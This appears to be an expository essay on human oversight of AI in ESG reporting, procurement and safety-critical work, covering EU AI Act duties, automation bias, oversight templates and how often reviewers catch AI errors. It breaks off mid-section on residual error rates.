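# Human oversight of deployed AI in ESG reporting, procurement and safety-critical operations

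## What human oversight means and where the law requires it

Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. Organisations now give this work to sustainability staff who read AI-drafted environmental, social and governance (ESG) disclosures before publication, officials who check the scores AI proposes for competing bids, and controllers who run power grids or air traffic with AI support. Psychologists and engineers studied people in similar roles decades before these systems existed, mostly in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The European Union has since included human oversight of AI in its legislation.

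In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north-east of England, began to use the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. An officer saw the category and then decided whether to charge the suspect or release them onto a rehabilitation programme. Although the decision was formally the officer's, officers frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. The EDPS does not say how often. Following the tool is no mistake when its assessment is right, but if an officer agrees with it whether or not it is right, the officer's approval adds nothing and the software has in effect decided who faces a charge.

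*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation. A colleague who happens to notice a wrong figure in a report does not count. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

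The EDPS uses a narrower idea of human oversight, the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It covers automated decision-making with or without AI, and it concentrates on real-time oversight because that is the last chance for a person to stop an output before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues add two slower layers. In the systemic layer, developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. These layers matter because an official who reads one bid score at a time may catch an error in that bid, but somebody has to look at a few hundred scores together to notice that the tool marks down small firms.

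The EDPS also distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, which improves decisions and is more than a formality, from "effective" oversight, which tangibly improves outcomes. The two overlap considerably because both involve better decisions. The distinction is still useful because a person may have the position and power to examine outputs seriously without outcomes improving, and an organisation chart cannot show whether they have improved.

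### Operators, overseers and the loop

The operator does the work with the AI system, and the overseer monitors the system and intervenes. Gaube and colleagues place the operator's work in a task layer and the overseer's in an oversight layer around it, and they stress that these are roles, which one person may combine. In their hospital example a radiologist reads scans with an AI tool, which is task work, and overrides the tool when it is wrong, which is oversight. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses, or a safety officer who watches for declining performance, has a place in the oversight layer only. The Durham officer held both roles at once. So do most people who review AI drafts or AI scores at a desk, and the combination has a price, because the person who should doubt the output is also the person who has to get the work finished. (The EDPS uses "operator" for the overseer,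 which confuses readers who move between the two texts.)

Forms of oversight also differ in when the person acts. In a talk included in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves AI output, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. If the person in the loop does nothing, the draft or score waits, whereas a system with a person on the loop keeps running. A tired reviewer in the loop therefore lets a queue build up or clicks "approve" to clear it, while a tired monitor on the loop leaves no visible sign until something goes wrong.

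What the overseer is there to achieve also varies. Gaube and colleagues name three aims and order them by difficulty:

- Handover: the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. This takes enough awareness of the situation to assume control safely.
- Error detection: the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, on the person's ability, and on whether the available interventions work.
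- Synergy: the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

Synergy is harder than error detection because overseers make mistakes of their own. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues of trouble among many cases without any, and a little arithmetic shows what follows. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let *h* be the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and *f* the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. If every catch leads to a correct result, the share of wrong results after review is

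*e* (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) *f*

and the review lowers the number of errors only if *eh* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the overseer catches 60% of its errors. That removes 3 errors. If the same person also spoils 4% of the 95 correct outputs, that adds 3.8, and the organisation would have made fewer mistakes with no review. The margin shrinks as the system improves: with 1 wrong output in 100 and the same hit rate, the overseer can afford to spoil only about 0.6% of the correct ones. The sum does count all errors alike, which is a real limitation. An overseer who prevents one fatal accident and causes ten trivial delays has done the job.

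A review that passes this test still does not achieve synergy if the person would have done better without the AI system. The EDPS lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including that people and machines together must outperform either alone.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system did not flag. Discussions often omit the second part, perhaps because such misses leave no trace. A reviewer who accepts a wrong emissions figure has at least looked at it, but one who checks only the passages the software marked will not see errors elsewhere.

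The EDPS describes how the tendency works in decision support. The system selects data, draws inferences and presents a few options, so software has already made a series of smaller decisions about what is relevant before the person decides. People defer more when the material is complicated or specialised and they feel unqualified to judge it. In one experiment with mammograms, both novice and experienced radiologists became less accurate when the AI suggestion was wrong. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is equivalent to an automated one. It advises that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume automation and design its oversight as if the system were acting on its own.

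Approval without scrutiny also has other causes, however, which call for other remedies. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records and issued debt notices from 2016 to 2019, many employees approved notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. Both were failures of oversight, as the EDPS says, but it would be a stretch to attribute either mainly to bias, and warnings about over-reliance would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited overrides.

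### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, divides the duty of oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. This duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The provider's half stands in *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes in consolidated form. Providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, under intended use and also under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Providers may build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate,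 the overseers must then be able to

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

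The last item is easy to satisfy for a scoring tool, which can stop scoring, but much harder for a system that is steering something. The article sets a number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This two-person rule has exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. They must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. They must keep any automatic system logs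 they control for at least six months. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace. Deployers can choose how to organise their own staff to meet these duties. Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the overseer can be an employee who uses the system or an outsider.

McClune (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says who the person in the loop is or exactly how to do the job. The complaint is half right, since Article 26 does list the qualities the person must have. On a plain reading, the Polish arrangement would have failed that test, because advisers lacked training and, in some offices, any real authority. Robodebt is a less clear case. The EDPS thinks the staff there had the power and understanding to override the system but, given their targets, no reason to. Article 26 also requires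 "necessary support", but it is debatable whether that includes freedom from such targets.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* raises a related objection. The Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but design and context both cause it, and the focus on providers deals adequately with neither. The objection seems sound, because a vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must clear in a day. Awareness is also a weak requirement and hard to enforce, since a person can know about over-reliance and still over-rely. Neither article of the Act sets a minimum hit rate or a minimum time per case. The word "effectively" in Article 14 could one day be read to require such a minimum, but the European technical standards that might define it are late.

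### When the duties apply

That delay is one reason the EU moved the dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk chapter, including Articles 14 and 26. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas of use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product legislation in Annex I. The original date for the Annex III systems was 2 August 2026.

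If a provider lawfully placed a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only after its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new units of the same type. An electricity company could therefore buy a tool in 2028 that was first sold in the summer of 2027 and have no duty under Article 26 to name an overseer for it. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

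Article 4 imposes a related duty that already applies to AI systems of every risk class. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff who work with these systems, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Before the July amendment, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### Which of the three kinds of work count as high-risk

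*High-risk AI systems*, by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product covered by the legislation in Annex I, or a safety component of one, where that legislation requires a third party to assess the product before sale. Or it may serve one of the purposes named in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas of that annex: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and training; employment; law enforcement; access to essential services; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes.

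Neither ESG reporting nor bid evaluation is on the list. The nearest entry, access to essential services, covers what individuals can obtain, such as public benefits, not which company wins a contract. The product route does not apply either, because a sustainability report is not a regulated product. Drafting disclosures or scoring tenders therefore does not by itself bring software under Articles 14 and 26. But classification depends on a system's purpose, not the department that runs it, so a module that assessed individual employees would need to be considered separately even if it came in an ESG package.

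For these two kinds of work, the AI Act does not require the vendor to build in an override or explain the system's limits to a reviewer. It also does not require the user to assign a trained person with authority or to keep logs. The literacy duty still applies. Reporting and procurement law may still make a person answerable for the result, but being answerable does not equip that person to find the errors. The buyer has to secure by contract whatever a reviewer needs in order to disagree with the system, such as the source passage behind an emissions figure or the reasons for a score.

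The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to only some safety-critical operations. Annex III covers AI systems used as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not cover air traffic. Civil aviation has its own regulation, and the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under that regulation. Vehicle approval law is also in Section B of Annex I, a group of product laws for which the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the sector, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to driverless cars either.

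In power, water and road traffic, whether a system is covered depends on whether it is a "safety component", a term the July amendment redefined. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only assist users, optimise performance or automate for convenience have no safety function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists as safety components a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, and an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network. It excludes a system that forecasts electricity demand. It also excludes one that warns a grid control centre of an impending outage, because that system is only one precaution among several, does not act by itself, and causes no outage if its warning is wrong.

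That last argument accounts for false alarms but not for missed ones. Controllers who rely on the warnings may stop looking for problems the system has not flagged, which is the less visible form of automation bias. Article 14 singles out systems that advise human decision-makers as needing the most attention to this bias, yet the Commission's examples place several advisory systems outside the article's scope, partly because a person makes the decision. The examples are also inconsistent. The same page classes anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not when it is "checked by the human operator".

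A grid company cannot yet treat these examples as settled law. They accompany the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, some weeks before the amendment changed the definition of a safety component. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, finds no formal timetable for adopting the draft.

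## Placing people in a workflow and giving them authority

Under the AI Act, deployers must give overseers competence, authority and support, but they decide where those people sit in a workflow and what each may do. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for working this out. It came out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany and is meant for developers, deployers, auditors and regulators. Users describe the work first, then how it is overseen, and finally what the overseers do in each case.

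### Mapping the work and its oversight

The description of the work has four entries. The task entry covers the goals, the possible harms and the outcomes the organisation uses to measure success. The AI system entry covers the system's inputs and outputs, how independently it acts, and its known weaknesses. The user entry covers the skills, discretion, duties and intentions of the people who use the system. The organisation entry covers the reporting lines, procedures and resources around them.

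In one completed example, radiologists read CT scans of the head to find bleeding, early signs of stroke and similar emergencies. The AI system flags suspicious scans, moves them up the worklist, marks suspect regions, attaches a confidence score and drafts wording for the report. It does worse when the patient moved during the scan or has had surgery, and when the scanner or the patients differ from those in its training data. The radiologist signs the report and may ignore anything the system suggests. The hospital sets targets for turnaround time, and out of hours it may send scans to an outside company that uses a different AI system. An oversight plan for the daytime system may therefore not fit the one used at night, which someone describing only the software could easily miss.

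The oversight half has four matching entries, for the oversight task, the tools, the personnel and the organisation. Whoever fills them in also lists ways the oversight itself can fail. In the CT example, confidence scores may be badly calibrated, so that the system is often wrong when it reports high confidence. False alarms may be so frequent that radiologists start ignoring alerts. A scan may never reach the AI server, and a radiologist who sees no flag could assume the system found nothing. The personnel entry records the overseers' skills, authority, responsibilities and intentions. The organisation entry covers procedures, committees, reporting channels and constraints such as time.

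The last part of the template is a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose the system flags a haemorrhage, but the radiologist suspects the bright spot is a harmless calcification. She monitors by checking the flag against earlier scans and the patient's symptoms. She assesses the risk by considering what would happen if colleagues acted on the flag. Then she decides to override it and intervenes by changing the report. The template has room for the details of each activity, such as which signals the overseer watches, how often, and where she records her reasons.

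Gaube and colleagues also break monitoring into conditions that can fail separately. The relevant cue has to reach the overseer, who has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Separating these conditions is useful when something goes wrong, because more training will not help a radiologist whose screen never shows the cue.

The cycle runs at three levels, and the CT example assigns different people to each.

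| Level | Who sits there | What they watch, and when | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist who reports the scan | Each AI output, against the scan and the patient's history, continuously | Ignore, override or correct the output; start an urgent clinical response |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, heads of imaging types, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly and after incidents | Restrict or suspend the tool; require an update or retraining |
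| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of patient harm and use outside the approved purpose, at set intervals and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

People at these levels are meant to pass problems to one another. If radiologists keep overriding false alarms in patients who have had brain surgery, a clinical safety officer who reviews the overrides as a group could notice the pattern. The department's governance committee could then limit the tool to other patients, and the clinical lead could report the fault to the vendor. These steps depend on a record of the overrides. If a radiologist ignores a flag without telling anyone and the software does not log her response, the safety officer cannot review it.

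The compliance level is the least coherent of the three because it groups a hospital's own compliance officer with a national regulator. Only the regulator can withdraw a product's approval, so an organisation that fills in the template would benefit from separating the two.

### What the hiring example revealed

In the hiring example, a system scores job interviews. Applicants record video answers to set questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the ratings to decide whom to invite for an interview in person. Poor sound causes transcription errors, and there are more of them if the applicant's first language is not English, so an applicant may get a low rating because of a bad microphone and an accent.

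The completed template lists three kinds of overseer. The hiring manager checks whether the rating is usable for each applicant, with the help of a tool that warns of poor audio and a high word error rate. A technician watches ratings across groups of applicants. Compliance officers judge whether the problems that others report amount to unfairness. (A word error rate is the share of words a transcript gets wrong. Measuring it normally takes a correct transcript for comparison, and the example does not explain where that would come from.)

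When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse across two formally designated overseers. They do not say which two, but the entries for the technician and the compliance officer suggest how it could happen. Both can stop the rating module at their own discretion, and no entry gives a figure at which either must act. The technician could therefore send a warning and leave the rest to compliance, while the compliance officer assumes that a technician who was really worried would have stopped the module already. The module would then go on rating applicants even though each had acted defensibly.

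The gap closes if one named person is required to stop the module when, for example, the ratings of non-native speakers fall a stated amount below those of other applicants. Adding a third person with the same discretion would not help. The template has an entry for each overseer's authority, but the instructions let users skip whatever seems irrelevant to their case, and the hiring example omits this entry. This makes the template quicker to complete, but it also lets an organisation skip the entry that would have caused an argument.

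Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the head CT. Co-authors who knew each field filled it in. They report that it clarified who was responsible for what and revealed risks they might otherwise have overlooked. That is plausible, but they were judging their own tool, and they did not measure whether it reduced harm to patients or applicants. Showing that it did would require a comparison. A working group in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues proposed measuring an AI system's performance with and without oversight, how long overseers take to resolve a problem, and how closely they follow the protocol.

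### Choosing how much a person is involved

The template records how much a person does, but it has no rule for choosing. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose one based on risk. They rate two things as low, medium or high. Model influence is the weight of the AI output relative to other evidence for the decision. Decision consequence is the potential impact of a wrong decision, and it takes in the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before harm occurs. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

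| Level of risk | Ratings that lead to it |
|---|---|
| High | Influence and consequence are both high |
| Medium-high | One is high and the other medium |
| Medium | Both are medium, or one is high and the other low |
| Low-medium | One is medium and the other low |
| Low | Both are low |

At the highest risk, they want a human in command, who keeps primary authority over the decision and uses the AI system only as support. They prescribe a human in the loop for medium to medium-high risk and accept a human on the loop for low to medium risk.

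The paper gives three examples. A model that recommends whether to approve bank loans has high influence and high consequence, so a loan officer is in command. A model that predicts which students may drop out has high influence but medium consequence, and a counsellor or teacher reviews its predictions before acting. Software that schedules patients' appointments has medium influence and low consequence, so it can run by itself while staff watch for anomalies.

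The scheme is easy to apply, which matters in a busy organisation, but its categories overlap. Medium risk falls within the range for both in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight. Being in command is also hard to distinguish from being in the loop, because the loan officer reviews recommendations one by one, much as the counsellor does. However, the loan officer also controls when the bank uses the model, including the power to pause it if it shows systematic bias. The scheme would be clearer if it described this difference as one of authority.

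A more serious difficulty is how the scheme treats detectability. When errors are hard to detect, the scheme raises the consequence rating and prescribes closer human involvement, but the reviewer then has to detect those same errors. The rating shows how much protection a decision needs but not whether a reviewer can provide it.

Speed causes similar trouble. Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest that collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles requires human confirmation or strict human authority. A collision seldom leaves time for either. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, state the general condition: human involvement fails when harm arrives sooner than a person can understand the situation and react. In symbols, a monitor can prevent harm only if

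*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

where *t*(harm) is the time from the system's error to the damage. If the condition fails, adding a person does nothing for that particular risk, however severe it is. Engineers have to build limits into the system beforehand, as they do for the control of fuel injection in a car engine.

Checking a decision after the fact can be enough if the decision is reversible. Banks, for example, miss some fraudulent payments as they happen but discover them soon enough to reverse them. Manheim and Homewood accept this kind of oversight where somebody can detect the error and correct it at a tolerable cost. It works badly if people detect the error late or its consequences have already spread.

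The three criteria seem to work best in the order of speed, reversibility and severity. Speed determines whether a person can intervene at all. If there is time, reversibility determines when the check must happen, and severity determines how much effort to spend on it. An AI-drafted emissions figure can be wrong for weeks without hurting anyone, provided somebody corrects it before publication. A wrong bid score is also easy to fix until the buyer signs the contract. Both kinds of work therefore have a natural point for human review, just before publication or signing, and the organisation loses little by holding the output there.

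### Control, oversight and maturity

Manheim and Homewood think the word "oversight" covers too much. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or during use to prevent a failure, and reserve "oversight" for work that happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance, such as audits, incident reports and appeals. In their terms, a radiologist who overrides a false flag exercises control and the committee that reviews a month of overrides conducts oversight, though Gaube and colleagues would call both oversight.

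They admit that the boundary between oversight and control is partly a matter of choice. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line may count as part of the system or as an outside check on it. But they insist that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control, so an alarm cannot prevent harm if the person it alerts has no way to intervene.

Manheim and Homewood propose that, for each method of supervision, the organisation document its timing, the risks it addresses, the part people play, the conditions it needs to work, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. The record of these conditions is the most useful addition to Gaube and colleagues' template. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something fails, which works only if someone notices. If the company later uses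 the same car for deliveries with nobody inside, that condition no longer holds, even though the software and written procedure are the same.

They also suggest a rough measure for organisations that have none, which is to multiply the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. They do not define these rates, but probably mean the share of outputs checked, the share of errors found in those outputs, and the share of found errors corrected. If errors are equally common in checked and unchecked outputs, a department that checks half its AI outputs, finds 60% of the errors in them and corrects 90% of what it finds removes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 27% of all errors, less than half of what the detection rate alone would suggest.

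To grade whole organisations, Manheim and Homewood adapt part of a maturity model for responsible AI from Microsoft. It has five levels:

1. Teams have no defined risks or no clear view of how their methods address them, and they publish nothing about their process.
2. Teams publicise their measures but have a patchy view of the risks and leave important ones unaddressed.
3. Teams map risks and methods correctly and in public, but no full process monitors all the important risks.
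4. Teams match measures to risks and weigh the trade-offs, but only in some phases of the system's life, or without continuous monitoring and reviews planned in advance.
5. Teams address all appropriate risks, including those disclosed for similar systems, document their measures before even internal use, and watch for new uses and remaining risks.

Manheim and Homewood dismiss controls at the lowest level of their scale as "safety-washing", a false assurance that may itself do harm. This usefully corrects the idea that any human check is better than none. But the scale relies heavily on public documentation, which suits a developer that releases AI models better than a purchasing department. No level requires a measured rate of caught errors, so an organisation could score quite high for its planning while its reviewers missed half the errors. Manheim and Homewood offer the model as a suggestion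 and do not test it.

### Who may correct, halt or escalate

The person best placed to notice an error often has the authority to correct that output but not to halt the whole system. In the CT example, the reporting radiologist may override any flag, but only senior staff may suspend the tool. Similarly, the hiring manager may disregard a rating but cannot stop the module. This division is defensible because anyone who switches off a shared tool after two bad outputs takes it away from every colleague. That reason is weaker when waiting is dangerous, and in their air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues give controllers and supervisors the authority to disable a malfunctioning system themselves.

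Frontline staff who cannot halt a system need a way to escalate to someone who has to respond. Otherwise they have what *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a "pseudo-option", meaning that they seem able to influence the system but cannot make a relevant difference. The paper's examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. A reporting inbox that nobody reads would also be a pseudo-option.

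The authority to halt a system is also of little use without a fallback that the organisation can keep running for more than an afternoon. The working group on hiring in the report by Langer and colleagues found it hard to define a "safe state" for a system that does not act in real time. Stopping the rating module injures nobody, but the applicants are still waiting and somebody now has to watch their videos. If the department has no staff for that, the technician who stopped the module will face pressure to restart it, whether or not the fault is gone.

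According to Gaube and colleagues, whether a person can feasibly intervene also depends on the effort required, the economic cost, the possible damage to their reputation and the risk that the intervention is a mistake. In their hiring example, the manager who oversees the ratings is also responsible for filling posts quickly and reports to a group leader. Accepting a rating takes seconds, while judging the applicant independently means watching the whole recording.

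Record-keeping also gives the manager a reason to accept low ratings. If she overrides one and the new employee does badly, her decision is on file, but if she accepts one and the company loses an excellent applicant, nobody will find out, because a rejected applicant has no job performance to measure. The CT example has a milder version of this problem. Radiologists document clinically significant discrepancies and escalations, so disagreeing with the system can create paperwork that agreeing does not. Even overseers without automation bias can learn from this that agreeing is safer for them.

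Managers can change some of these incentives by asking overseers to explain a random sample of acceptances as well as their overrides, and by counting review time as work when setting targets. Manheim and Homewood also recommend whistle-blower protection and independent channels for escalation. Kandikatla and Radeljić say that authority implies the independence to question and challenge AI outputs. The advice is sensible, but none of it comes with measurements of its effect on how often overseers intervene.

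### Whether oversight mandates do harm

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, 8 pieces of policy guidance, and 10 documents on two controversial kinds of US risk assessment, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, so his criticism concerns the real-time level.

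Many of these policies allow an agency to use an algorithm if a person oversees the decision. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases but requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. Green reads the research as showing that people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them. If so, the agency can easily meet the condition while the public gets little protection. The agency can also point to the reviewer when critics object to the algorithm. A tool too faulty to use alone thus becomes acceptable because a person reviews its output, even though that person cannot reliably correct its faults. Vendors and agencies can also shift accountability for any harm the tool causes onto low-ranking staff.

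Green's claim about what people can do is empirical and predates the current generation of AI systems. His argument also works if we assume only that a policy requires a reviewer but doesn't require anyone to show that the review works. The approval then looks the same whether the reviewer catches most errors or none. The European Commission's draft guidelines come close to what he warns of by keeping several advisory systems out of the high-risk class partly because a person makes the decision.

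Green would still allow human review and government use of algorithms, but under a two-stage process he calls "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed human oversight is effective and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Some algorithms would fail the first stage regardless of human oversight, for instance because they violate fundamental rights.

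Madeleine Elish objects that when automation fails, the nearest person may take the blame, which protects the system and those who built it. In a 2019 paper she introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Gaube and colleagues cite her when warning that responsibility can shift from designers and organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats. Oversight arrangements make this easy because there is a named person whose job was to stop the error. Kandikatla and Radeljić pass on a similar warning from medicine, where both clinicians and patients could take the blame for the failures of an opaque AI system.

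Overseers without control may also see their own role differently. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study of people who oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The study covers how overseers see themselves, not how employers or courts would treat them. It does suggest that an organisation could hold someone responsible for an outcome that the person never felt able to influence.

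### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues respond to the criticism of oversight by asking when it is effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and they hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it.
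- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

How much power an overseer needs to intervene depends on the setting. A factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its output and report problems to the provider. An overseer's self-control depends on the nature of the work as well as on freedom from coercion. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, even a conscientious overseer lacks self-control.

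In their view, the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The formula is a fairly good answer to Elish. An overseer who could not change the outcome, did not know enough or could not act freely was not morally responsible, and the blame belongs elsewhere. The facts that excuse the overseer also show that the organisation's safeguard did not work, so a manager cannot consistently claim both that the oversight was sound and that the overseer had no way to prevent the harm. However, the formula only covers who deserves blame, and does not stop a company from dismissing the nearest employee.

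The reply is weaker against Green, who could accept all four conditions and say that real workplaces seldom meet them. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the research is mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They also describe a design that gives the person a narrower job. For each case, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone; if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people who chose from such a set made the combined decisions more accurate. This fairly answers the claim that people add nothing, although no one reviews the cases in which the system is confident and wrong.

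The conditions are also difficult to apply, because epistemic access means knowing enough to reduce the risk. Whenever an overseer misses an error, an investigator can conclude that access was insufficient. Used this way, the conditions can't predict failures. Testing whether they are met requires measuring, before the system goes into use, whether the override works, how many planted errors the reviewer finds, and whether the reviewer's attention lasts through a shift.

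Intentions are harder to measure, and an organisation can easily undermine them. The hiring manager may sincerely want to treat applicants fairly but also want to fill the post by Friday. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, acknowledges that designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests or bad intentions. It suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely. That may be so, but in the manager's case it would be more direct to remove the conflict by giving the check to someone who does not have to fill the post.

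Green's proposal and the four conditions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Sterz and colleagues describe what an overseer needs, and Green says who must prove that the overseer has it, and when. Under the two combined, a public buyer that wanted to use AI to score bids would have to show, before the first tender, that its evaluators find enough of the errors planted in a trial run. If they did not, naming one of them as the responsible reviewer would not justify using the AI.

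## How often reviewers catch AI errors

In most experiments, professionals reviewing wrong AI output catch between a fifth and three-fifths of the errors. The tasks range from reading mammograms to answering patients' messages, and some errors are much easier to see than others, so no single rate applies to all reviewers. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare each decision with a known diagnosis.

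### Review as signal detection

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar operators, who had to tell aircraft from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs among acceptable ones. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between receiving a cue, noticing it and interpreting it, and a reviewer can fail at any of these steps. Suppose an AI-drafted report gives a factory's electricity use in megawatt-hours, while the bill gives the same number in kilowatt-hours. A reviewer who sees only the draft has no cue. If the bill is attached, she may compare the numbers but not the units. If she notices that the units differ, she may wrongly conclude that the error is in the bill.

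A reviewer who notices something odd still has to decide whether it is odd enough to act on. Signal detection theory therefore separates her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her threshold, which is how suspicious she must be before she objects. If she lowers her threshold, she catches more errors but also changes more outputs that were correct. Telling her to "be more critical" probably does little except lower her threshold. To catch more errors without spoiling more of the correct outputs, she needs better sensitivity, which depends on what she can see, what she knows and how long she has.

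The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

where *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false override rate and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who objects to right and wrong outputs equally often has a *d′* of 0. One who catches 60% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs has a *d′* of about 2.6. The measure assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, which is a convenience more than a finding.

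### When review lowers the error rate

If *e* is again the share of AI outputs that are wrong, the residual error rate, or share of results still wrong after review, is

*R* = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

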